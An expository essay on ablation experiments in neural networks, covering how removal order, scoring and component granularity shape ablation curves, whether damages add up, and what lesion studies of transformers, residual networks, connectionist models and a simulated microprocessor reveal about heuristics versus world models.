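# Ablation curves and additivity: what removing parts of a trained network shows about how it works

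## What is an ablation curve, and what is it supposed to reveal?

Ablation means removing part of a trained neural network to find out how much the rest depended on it. A researcher switches off some of the network's parts, runs it again on the same test questions and compares the scores. The researcher then repeats this with more and more parts switched off and plots the score against the number removed to get an ablation curve.

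Researchers use ablation curves because a neural network may do its task well without anyone knowing how. Nobody writes its procedure by hand. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the weights) until the outputs fit the examples. On one account, the network has learned many narrow rules of thumb. On another, it has formed an internal model of whatever the inputs describe, and computes its answers from that. Ablation curves seem to offer an easy way to tell the two apart. As parts are removed, a network made of many rules should get worse gradually, while one that depends on a single shared model should hold up until it loses an indispensable part, and then fail.

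### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described everything after that as a running sum. Each layer takes the current vectors as input, computes something from them, and adds the result back. They call the running sum the residual stream. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, write out one layer's work in a form equivalent to

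$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, $a_l$ is what the layer's attention block adds, and $m_l$ is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds.

The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, each head gathers information from the residual stream at the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the stream at the current token. The MLP processes each token position separately. The attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, write the MLP's output as a sum over neurons. Each neuron's term is a fixed output vector multiplied by the neuron's activation, a number that depends on the input.

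After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the simplest setting, the most probable token is the answer. Suppose a network completing "226 − 68 =" gives 158 a logit of 12 and the strongest wrong answer, 148, a logit of 10. The margin is 2, so 158 is about seven times as probable as 148, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

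The effects of removing parts of a transformer don't necessarily add up, even though its vectors always do. They do add up in one very simple case, a transformer with a single layer and no MLP. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the algebra for this case: the final vector is the sum of the token embeddings and the heads' outputs, and a logit is that vector projected onto one column of the unembedding matrix. Deleting a head therefore changes the margin over a named rival by that head's own term, whatever else is missing. (This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues also set aside.) With a second layer, the effects may no longer add up, because the first-layer heads' vectors are also inputs to the second layer, so deleting one of those heads changes what the later heads compute.

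### Removing a component

A component here is any part of the network that a researcher can remove separately: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a filter in an image network, or a direction in the space of activations. Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, because later layers still need a vector of the right size. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists the usual replacements. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another input chosen at random.

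These operations have different effects. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference average and a deviation that depends on the current input. Zeroing the head removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing neurons' values with those from another input lowered accuracy more than replacing them with zeros or averages. The researchers expected this, because such a replacement pushes the network towards a wrong answer as well as withholding the right information.

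The damage from removing a set of components $S$ is the intact network's performance minus the performance after ablation:

$$D(S) = P(\text{intact}) - P(\text{without } S)$$

If accuracy falls from 95% to 66%, the damage is 29 points. Removing almost anything does some damage, so that number means little without a comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares removing a circuit with removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types. A circuit is a subset of components that accounts for most of a network's behaviour on a task, and ablation is one of the standard tests of whether a proposed circuit is the real one.

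### Drawing the curve

Drawing an ablation curve requires choosing which components to remove, in what order, and how to score the remaining network. Each choice can change the curve's shape.

The order of removal has the most visible effect on an ablation curve. Zhang and colleagues scored every attention head in the language model Gemma3-12B-IT by whether it mainly combines information from several sources or mainly preserves information already there. They then removed heads cumulatively in three orders. Accuracy fell most when they removed the combining heads first, moderately when they removed heads in random order, and least when they removed the preserving heads first. An ablation curve for a network is therefore only well defined once the order of removal is specified.

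Random orderings can also mislead. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares a fixed ranking of heads with five random orderings. Each random curve is nested, meaning that heads removed at one point stay removed, so an unlucky early removal affects the rest of the curve. The random sets also match the ranked sets in the number of heads but not in how those heads are spread across layers. If the ranking favours certain layers, part of the gap between its curve and the random ones may come from the choice of layers rather than the ranked property.

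The result of an ablation also depends on how finely the network is divided into components. The five models in Li and Subramani's main experiments have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts MLP neurons. With heads and blocks, removing a task's own circuit hurt that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did, which on its own would suggest that the tasks share mechanisms. Removing a task's own circuit hurt it far more than removing another's when the components were neurons, so an experiment on neurons alone would have led to roughly the opposite conclusion.

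*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) reports an experiment that removed randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% and recorded both accuracy and cross-entropy loss, a penalty that rises as the correct token's probability falls. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, while the loss and the margin also capture smaller changes. Step size also limits what the curve can show. On a curve with ten points, a drop caused by one neuron looks the same as a drop spread evenly over a tenth of the neurons.

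### Bags of heuristics and world models

Nikankin and colleagues use "bag of heuristics" to mean a combination of many memorised rules, each of which responds to a pattern in the input and slightly changes the output. For example, one neuron they describe raises the logits of the numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction falls in that range. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can give the correct token the highest logit.

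In a two-part essay from 2025, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasted this picture with the idea of a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes world models as compressed models of how some aspect of the world works, which capture causes and can be used to make predictions, but warns that the term has no agreed definition. Possible examples range from a look-up table of stored answers, which may not count as a world model at all, through a static map and an orrery (a moving mechanical model of the planets), to a full simulator.

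*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* applies the contrast to OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encode the state of the board, and changing that encoding changes its moves. But other researchers found that it seems to work out the board from many local rules, such as "if B4 was not played before A4, then B4 is empty." Individual rules are sometimes wrong or contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the correct board. Mitchell compares the rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which also predicted well, and doubts that they would carry over to a 10×10 board. She distinguishes a world model from a bag of heuristics by how compact it is and how well it copes with new situations. Neither part of the essay makes a prediction about ablation.

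Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to make the term exact. Take their example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a living room, an observation function $\alpha$ (the camera) turns it into input data $X$, and the network computes motor commands $Y$. Split the network in the middle: $f_1$ carries the input to internal activations $Z$, and $f_2$ carries those activations to the output. Let $M$ be a simplified description of the world, here the robot's position on a floor plan, and let $\varphi_1$ be the function that gives the correct description for any state of the room. Then $Z$ contains the world model $M$ if some function $g$ recovers it from the activations:

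$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Reading the position out of the network gives the same result as finding it from the room itself. Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ have to be simple ($g$ is usually linear), since a complex $g$ could compute the position even if the network had not.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. Li and colleagues call the model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could compute $M$ from the raw input, and "emergent" only if no such function could compute it from the output. The model is "causal" if $M$ predicts some varying aspect of what the network does, and "causally complete" if $M$ fully determines the output. They do not expect anyone to find a causally complete model in a system like ChatGPT.

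This definition doesn't specify where $M$ is in the network or how $f_1$ computes it. One neuron could encode $M$, or ten thousand could each encode a little of it, and a bag of heuristics could compute it. Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine a world model with assorted heuristics, and they cite earlier studies of OthelloGPT as an example. This makes it hard to use ablation to decide which of the two a network has, because it can have both.

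### Two claims, and who has made them

The prediction with which this section began contains two claims, and they can fail separately.

The shape claim is about the curve: a bag of heuristics degrades gradually as components go, and a network that relies on a shared world model fails suddenly. The additivity claim is about how damages combine. In a bag of heuristics, the damage from removing a set equals the sum of the damages from removing each member alone,

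$$D(S) = \sum_{i \in S} D(\{i\}),$$

while in a network with a shared model the components interact, and the sum comes out wrong.

A sharp drop in an ablation curve and an interaction between components can each occur without the other. Suppose the damage from removing each of ten components adds perfectly, with one removal lowering performance by 55 points and the other nine lowering it by 5 each. The curve drops sharply when the first component is removed, even though none of the components interact. If removing any $k$ of the ten components instead lowers performance by a total of $k^2$ points, the curve bends smoothly downwards as the loss grows from 1 to 4 to 9 and eventually to 100. But the components do interact, because removing any two lowers performance by 4 points, while the separate removals predict a loss of 2.

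Researchers have published parts of this prediction, and Nikankin and colleagues come close to stating the heuristics half. They state that each heuristic only slightly raises the correct answer's logit. When they removed all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts it should cover fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. They give two reasons why it did not fall further: some heuristics miss prompts that they should cover, and the other types still support the right answer. It is an extrapolation from this partial loss to predict a steady decline, with each removed component lowering the score by the same amount. The extrapolation is shaky if the score is accuracy, because the heuristics add to logits, and accuracy need not fall in proportion to them.

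Other published work also reports sudden collapse but explains it differently. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes language models that break down only when a researcher disables every member of a small set of critical neurons at once, and attributes this to "cooperative dependency" among them. Since removing any smaller subset doesn't cause a collapse, the neurons seem to compensate for one another. This redundancy is nearly the opposite of reliance on a single indispensable part. Interactions also occur in simpler networks. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing pairs of units from a shallow network that classifies handwritten digits did more harm than the two single removals combined.

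An older result is some evidence against the claim about the curve's shape. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that networks which generalise well depend less on individual units than networks which generalise badly. If world models are what make a network generalise, as Mitchell suggests, one might have expected networks that generalise well to depend more on crucial parts. The finding concerns individual units rather than whole ablation curves, so it does not refute the claim, but it should lower confidence in it.

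A network that uses a world model need not fail suddenly when an experimenter removes its components. If $M$ fixes the output, then wiping out $M$ wipes out everything the network can do. But removing a component wipes out $M$ only if that component is a bottleneck, meaning that the network has no other way to compute or carry $M$. Neither Mitchell's account nor the definition from Li and colleagues requires a world model to have a bottleneck.

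## Why should heuristics fail gradually and a shared model all at once?

Whether a network fails gradually or suddenly depends on more than whether it uses heuristics or a world model. Two imaginary networks illustrate what else each outcome requires. Each has 20 components and must choose between one correct answer and one rival.

### A network that votes

In the first network, each component applies one rule of thumb and adds a small, fixed amount to the margin, the correct answer's lead over the rival, regardless of which other components are running. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe such a component in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The network has to finish a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to Mary's lead over John, however large that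 lead already was.

Let each of the 20 components add 0.3, and let the rival start 2.0 ahead. The intact margin is 20 × 0.3 − 2.0 = 4.0, and after the removal of any $k$ components it is

$$\text{margin}(k) = 4.0 - 0.3k.$$

The order of removal makes no difference, and removing five components lowers the margin by 1.5, five times as much as removing one. The margin therefore falls in a straight line. The answer still changes abruptly, at the fourteenth removal, when the margin drops from 0.1 to −0.2. For accuracy to fall gradually, the test must contain many questions with different intact margins. The network gets a question with an intact margin of 1.0 wrong at the fourth removal, but gets one that starts at 4.0 right until the fourteenth.

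### A network with a bottleneck

The second network computes its answer from an internal model of the situation. It should fail suddenly if the answer depends on that model alone, one component is indispensable to the model, and the network has no other rules to fall back on. In that case, removing any of the other 19 components does no damage, so the network works perfectly until it loses the indispensable one and then fails completely.

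Li and colleagues use the term "causal completeness" for the assumption that the answer depends on the model alone. They think this may be possible in networks trained on synthetic tasks such as modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). For general-purpose systems, they speculate that researchers can at best hope to find a "local" world model, which explains the output only for certain inputs. The cliff would then be smaller. If a local model covers a tenth of the test questions, destroying it affects at most a tenth of the answers, and the drop may be hard to see in the overall curve.

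The bottleneck network fails suddenly without any interaction between components, because all the damage comes from one of them. Interactions appear only when at least two components are indispensable. With two such components, removing either one lowers accuracy by 100 points. Removing both also lowers it by 100 points, although the separate drops add up to 200.

### How averaging hides a cliff

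A researcher who doesn't know which component is indispensable might remove components at random, repeat the experiment many times and average the curves. After $k$ removals, the indispensable component is still in place with probability

$$\frac{\binom{19}{k}}{\binom{20}{k}} = 1 - \frac{k}{20}.$$

Average accuracy is 95% after one removal, 75% after five and 50% after ten. The averaged curve is a straight line, even though accuracy in each run stays at 100% and then drops to zero.

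The voting network's margin also falls in a straight line, for the same reason. When a researcher removes $k$ of $n$ components at random, each component has a $k/n$ chance of being removed. If damages add, the average damage is therefore $k/n$ times the total, whether the components share that total equally or one accounts for all of it. Additivity predicts a straight averaged line, but the line doesn't show how many components matter.

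With the wrong score, the two networks' curves can even swap shapes. On the single question with an intact margin of 4.0, the voting network goes from right to wrong at the fourteenth removal in every run, so its accuracy averaged over runs drops all at once, while the bottleneck network's declines gradually. A researcher who expected heuristics to produce the gradual decline would misidentify both networks.

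More indispensable components make the averaged curve steeper without making it look like a cliff. If the network needs three particular components, the share of runs that survive five random removals is

$$\frac{\binom{17}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{15 \times 14 \times 13}{20 \times 19 \times 18} \approx 0.40.$$

The share is 0.85 after one removal and 0.11 after ten, which looks like a steady decline on a graph. The average drops abruptly only when the number of indispensable components is close to 20, because nearly any first removal then causes total failure.

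Reliability engineers use the same calculation. For systems that either work or don't, Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, count the states with $k$ failed parts in which the system still works, and divide by the number of ways to choose $k$ parts. One of their examples has three parts and works if part 3 works or if parts 1 and 2 both do. It survives any single failure and one of the three possible pairs of failures, so the average runs 1, 1, 1/3, 0. After two failures the system works if part 3 is the one left and has failed otherwise, so no actual state has the value 1/3. Lagos and Ávila point out that a maintenance rule based only on the number of failed parts throws away the information about which parts failed.

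Lagos, Navarro and Olivero (2026) explain in *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* that a system of this kind is equivalent, as far as probabilities go, to a random mixture of threshold systems. A threshold system fails once a given number of its parts have failed, whichever parts they are. The voting network, scored on one question, is a threshold system that fails once 14 parts are removed. The bottleneck network has the same averaged curve as a collection of 20 threshold networks, one failing at each removal from the first to the twentieth, so averaging over random removal orders cannot distinguish it from that collection.

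The same thing can happen when researchers average over networks instead of removal orders. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) describes 20 trained networks of simulated spiking neurons, each with a group of units modelled on a type of brain cell. Switching that group off did not change accuracy in 16 of the networks, but lowered it from 0.989 to 0.620 in one. The average drop of 0.021 suggests a slight dependence on the group, but almost nine tenths of that drop comes from the one network.

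Published curves should therefore show the individual runs, or at least their spread. After ten removals, the voting network's margin is 1.0 in every run, whereas half of the bottleneck network's runs are at full accuracy and half at zero. The order of removal matters as much. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* gives an example from the wiring of the internet. Randomly removing up to 2.5% of the nodes left the network's diameter (roughly, how many links separate its nodes) unchanged, but removing the same share starting with the best-connected nodes more than tripled it.

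### Serial and parallel arrangements

Removing the most important components first can expose a cliff, but whether it does depends on how the components are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of three components, A, B and C, in which only C feeds the output. In an AND arrangement, C works only if both A and B do. This is a serial dependency, as when a later attention head needs the output of an earlier one. In an OR arrangement, either A or B is enough, as when a network has a backup head that can do the same job. Removing A alone breaks the AND arrangement but not the OR arrangement.

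Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which C receives the sum of A and B. This is the voting network on a small scale. They built all three from a one-layer toy transformer with two heads, changing only the function applied to the heads' summed output and, for the ADDER, the size of one head's contribution. The damages from removing the heads follow from their settings:

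| Arrangement | Intact output | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They sorted the connections between components into the three types and removed either one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR result is weaker evidence than the others because it was close to guaranteed, since the sorting method labels a connection OR partly on the basis that removing it alone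 does little. It is more informative that OR connections into a component came almost entirely from components with the same function, while AND connections usually came from components with different functions.

Suppose a researcher now ranks components by the damage each does when removed alone, and removes them from the top of the list. The results for four idealised networks of 20 components are as follows:

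| Network | Most important first | Random order: 5 removed | 10 removed | 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes (margin) | Falls by 0.3 each time | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| One indispensable component | Fails at the first removal | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Three indispensable components (AND) | Fails at the first removal | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Any one of three components suffices (OR) | All components tie at zero damage | 99% | 89% | 60% |

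(The random-order figures for the last three networks are average accuracies.)

Removing components in ranked order reveals the sudden collapse in the second and third networks, but it cannot distinguish them, because the first removal destroys either one. Only the damage from removing each component alone shows how many are indispensable. In the OR network the ranking is useless, because no single removal does any damage. In a larger network that also contains components whose removal does visible damage, the ranking would put the three interchangeable ones near the bottom, and the collapse would come late. Updating the ranking during the search helps only a little. In Chen and colleagues' toy OR arrangement, a search that permanently deleted any connection whose loss did little harm kept only one of the two heads, and which one it kept depended on the order of the search.

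A sudden drop can therefore come from breaking a serial chain or from removing the last of a set of backups, and neither requires a world model. The timing of the drop helps distinguish them. A collapse at the first important removal suggests a serial chain or a bottleneck, while a long plateau followed by a collapse suggests redundancy.

In all of these idealised networks, removing more components never helps, but in real networks it can. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small with the outputs the same heads gave on a sentence with different names. Doing this to the 26 heads of the circuit for the John-and-Mary task lowered the margin by 4.75, but doing it to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped while the circuit was intact and pushed towards the wrong name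 once it was gone. If the circuit were removed first, the ablation curve would fall and then rise, which neither a vote of helpful rules nor a single bottleneck can produce.

### What the prediction assumes

Even if removing components never helps, the contrast between gradual and sudden failure depends on four further assumptions:

- The remaining components do not compensate for the missing one. If they do, early removals look too cheap, and a network of independent rules can show a plateau and then a collapse.
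- The score preserves additivity, as the margin does in the voting network and accuracy does not.
- The components that the researcher removes match the units that the network uses. If one attention head applied ten of the voting network's 20 rules, removing it would cut the margin from 4.0 to 1.0 in a single step. If one rule needed two neurons, removing either neuron would cost as much as removing both, and a pure bag of heuristics would show interactions.
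- The world model passes through a bottleneck and is not itself spread over many components. Li and colleagues think it plausible that a transformer reads its world model from the residual stream, and writes to it, at several layers. Removing a component at one layer might then leave most of the model intact, and accuracy could fall as gradually as it would in a network of separate rules.

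## Why was graceful degradation first read as a sign of distributed representation?

Long before anyone ablated a transformer, psychologists had noticed that damaged brains tend to fail gradually. They took this as a sign that knowledge is spread over many units working together, and so as a reason to doubt that the mind runs on separate rules.

The observation goes back to the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who trained rats to run mazes in the 1920s and removed pieces of their cerebral cortex. The rats' errors depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed, and much less on where. He called this mass action, the principle that the loss in a complex function is proportional to the total damage. He also proposed equipotentiality, the principle that the intact parts can take over the work of the destroyed ones.

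Mass action amounts to the claim that an ablation curve is a straight line whatever the order of removal. This doesn't imply that the cortex stores a maze everywhere at once. A rat can learn a maze by sight, smell and touch. If each sense had its own patch of cortex, a larger lesion would hit more patches, and errors would rise with the size of the lesion even though each patch did a separate job.

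### The argument from parallel distributed processing

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, brought the idea to artificial neural networks. They wrote that performance deteriorates gradually as more neurons die, with "no single critical point where performance breaks down", and called this graceful degradation. They contrasted it with a conventional computer program, where a faulty instruction does no harm until the program runs it, and then that process stops working. Networks of simple connected units degrade as brains do, and Rumelhart and McClelland counted this in favour of such networks as models of the mind.

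Their explanation depends on how a network stores information. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the same book, call a representation local if each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Suppose a network stores 100 facts. If the storage is local, destroying one unit erases one fact and leaves the other 99 intact. If it is distributed, destroying one unit slightly degrades all 100, but the network can still recover each of them until the damage becomes too severe.

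Average scores don't distinguish these two networks, at least for modest damage. The local network still gets 90 of the 100 facts right after losing ten units, which is a graceful decline. So gradual failure counts against the serial program, but it doesn't rule out local storage. Ruling that out requires looking at which facts go wrong and how.

### Damaging networks to imitate patients

Researchers soon began to do that by damaging small networks and comparing their mistakes with those of people who had suffered brain injuries. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words through 20 intermediate units. Removing single intermediate units barely changed the network's average accuracy, with only 1.4% of responses wrong, but 59% of those wrong responses were the exact meaning of another word.

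In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice applied the method to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients may read "forest" as "tree". Their network had 28 letter units, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as whether a thing has legs. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped make the features consistent with one another. The network learned 40 short words. Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and sorted the resulting errors. Given CAT, the damaged network might answer "cot" (a visual error), "dog" (a semantic error), "rat" (both) or "mug" (neither).

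Damage at almost every site produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than chance, although one would expect visual errors from damage near the letters and semantic errors from damage near the meanings. The only exception was damage to the connections leading into the clean-up units, which the network tolerated best. The type of error was therefore a poor guide to where the damage was. Later simulations of a plain feed-forward network produced the same mixture of errors, which suggests that the clean-up loop wasn't responsible for it.

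Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, modeled a more striking pattern, in which some patients lose their knowledge of living things but keep most of what they know about objects. One patient could identify 6% of pictures of living things and 90% of pictures of nonliving things. Their network had no separate store for living things, although such a store in the brain would be the obvious explanation. It had 60 units for visual features and 20 for functional features (what a thing does or is for), and it learned to link names and pictures for ten living and ten nonliving things. The patterns for living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, compared with 9.4 and 6.7 for nonliving things. These proportions came from an experiment in which students underlined visual or functional descriptions in dictionary definitions.

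They then destroyed growing shares of the visual units, with five random lesions at each level. The last column shows how closely the damaged network's pattern over the semantic units matched the correct one, on a scale where the intact network scores 1.

| Visual units destroyed | Correct, nonliving things | Correct, living things | Match, living things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
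| 20% | 97% | 98% | 0.84 |
| 40% | 91% | 86% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 88% | 70% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 80% | 22% | 0.40 |
| 99% | 73% | 5% | 0.32 |

At the last step, accuracy on living things matched guessing among the 20 items. Destroying functional units had the opposite effect. At 99% damage, accuracy was still perfect for living things but had fallen to 73% for nonliving things. The network was divided only by type of feature, yet damaging it produced what looked like the loss of whole categories.

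The table also shows that how graceful the degradation looks depends on the measure. Between 60% and 80% damage, accuracy on living things fell by 48 points, but the underlying match fell by only 0.19, not much more than at earlier steps. As with the voting network, the sharp drop in accuracy comes largely from the scoring rule, which counts an answer as correct if it is closer to the right item than to any of the other 19.

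The robustness depended on training as well as distributed representation. During training, Farah and McClelland shrank every weight by 2% after each pass through the examples, which stops any single connection from becoming too important. The same lesions did far more damage to a version that used the same distributed patterns but was trained without this step.

The parts of a distributed network can also interact. In Farah and McClelland's network, destroying visual units damaged knowledge about the *functions* of living things, although the functional units were intact. Farah and McClelland call this a "critical mass" effect. Units in a pattern support one another, and once enough of them are gone, the rest can't reach their proper values. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues describe a related effect on a larger scale in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*.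 In people and animals, damage to one side of the brain often does little, while damage to both sides can be catastrophic, even when the total amount is the same. This is hard to reconcile with mass action, but Schapiro and colleagues found the same difference in a distributed network.

### What a double dissociation can prove

The neuropsychologists who studied such patients had a more demanding test than gradual decline, called double dissociation, in which each of two patients can do what the other can't. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives the example of two people with different reading impairments. One could read every regular and made-up word presented, but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that reading uses two separate modules, one that applies spelling rules and one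 that looks up whole words.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation in a network with no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the network learned to get from spelling to meaning for both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back through the network, and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, while damaging the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. The standard reasoning would have led to the false conclusion that each kind of word had its own module.

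Bullinaria and Nick Chater had argued in 1995 that a fully distributed network, if it isn't too small, shows only single dissociations, in which regular items survive damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria writes that individual units were acting as modules in the very small networks that had seemed to show double dissociations. He thinks Plaut's result differs from theirs more in terminology than in conclusion. This view has some merit, because Plaut's two sets of connections did different jobs, even though neither job was "concrete words" or "abstract words".

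Double dissociations can also arise when ablation curves cross. Suppose two tasks rely on the same units, but task 1 suffers more from mild damage and task 2 more from severe damage. A mildly injured patient will then be better at task 2 and a severely injured one better at task 1, even though the tasks don't have separate modules. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact, and cites a network by Joseph Devlin and others as an example. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen report that both localised and widespread damage to their network could produce category-specific losses. Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* treats the apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network as the two tails of a bell curve, because if a network is damaged at random often enough, some runs will look selective in one direction and some in the other.

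None of this shows that the brain lacks modules. *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment* (Hillis and Caramazza, 1991) described two patients with damage mainly to the left temporal lobe. One had kept the names of animals better than other words, and the other had lost them more badly. Hillis and Caramazza took this as evidence that the brain does organise word meanings by category. Mahon and Caramazza (2009) later concluded from patients and brain imaging that the kind of object and the type of sensory information both shape the organisation. Farah and McClelland had shown only that a separate store for living things isn't needed to explain the patients, not that no such store exists. Chater's conclusion seems right that a pattern of damage can be evidence for or against a particular model, but no general rule lets us infer the structure of the mind from double dissociations.

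### Deleting layers from residual networks

When deep learning researchers ran the same kind of experiment, they again found a smooth decline but explained it differently. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted whole layers from two image classifiers. The first was a 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Deleting any one of its layers reduced its accuracy to chance. The second was a residual network with 54 modules, each of which adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do. Deleting one module made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that shrink the image, in which case the effect was modest.

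Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. For a residual network with two modules, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

Information can skip both modules, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each additional module doubles the number of paths, so 54 modules give $2^{54}$. Deleting a module removes only the half of the paths that run through it. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

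Veit and colleagues then deleted several randomly chosen modules at once. The error rate rose smoothly from about 6% for the intact network to around 20% after ten deletions. Ten deletions left $2^{44}$ paths, about a thousandth of the original number. (The paper gives the factor as $10^{-6}$, but $2^{-10}$ is about $10^{-3}$.) After 20 deletions, performance dropped severely. Shuffling the modules also raised the error smoothly, even though the network had not been trained with them in the new order. They concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles, which are collections of separately trained models that vote, because ensembles also decline smoothly as they lose members.

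How could a network survive the loss of 99.9% of its paths? Their answer is that most of the paths never mattered. Almost all of the training signal travelled along paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of the total. Short paths are also more likely to survive. After $d$ deletions from $n$ modules, the share of paths of length $x$ that remain open is

$$\frac{\binom{n-d}{x}}{\binom{n}{x}}.$$

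For paths through ten modules, this comes to about 10% after ten deletions and 0.5% after 20, which fits the late drop. As a further check, they trained a network using only a random 23 of the 54 modules at each step, so that training used mainly short paths. This network did as well as the one trained with all 54 modules, with an error of 5.96% against 6.10%.

The experiment is good evidence that no ordinary module is a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that the network is an ensemble. The $2^{54}$ paths all run through the same 54 modules, so they can't fail independently. Their contributions also don't simply add up, because $f_2$ is a nonlinear function applied to a sum. Veit and colleagues grant that these networks are not strict ensembles. VGG also spreads its information over many units in each layer, yet it fails at the first deletion. Whether a network degrades gracefully therefore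 depends on what the experimenter removes and whether the signal can bypass it, as well as on how the network stores information.

Transformers have the same skip connections, so the path count applies to them too, but recent results suggest that it leaves much of their response to ablation unexplained. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reported in 2025 that models collapsed after losing a small set of neurons, even though an enormous number of paths remained open. In the 2026 Gemma experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the damage depended on what the removed heads did as well as on how many were removed.

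### A machine with known workings

Researchers can check what lesions reveal by trying them on a device that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used an accurate simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games.

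Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" for a neuroscientist to announce the discovery of Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another doesn't. A transistor whose loss has no effect is just as hard to interpret, since it might have a backup or these games might never use it. They think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game.

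They didn't disable transistors cumulatively, but their counts imply roughly how an ablation curve would begin. After two random removals, at most 31% of the damaged chips could still start even one game, and after five, at most 5% could. This failure would be very abrupt, in a machine that executes a list of instructions and needs no internal model of anything.

### One observation, two explanations

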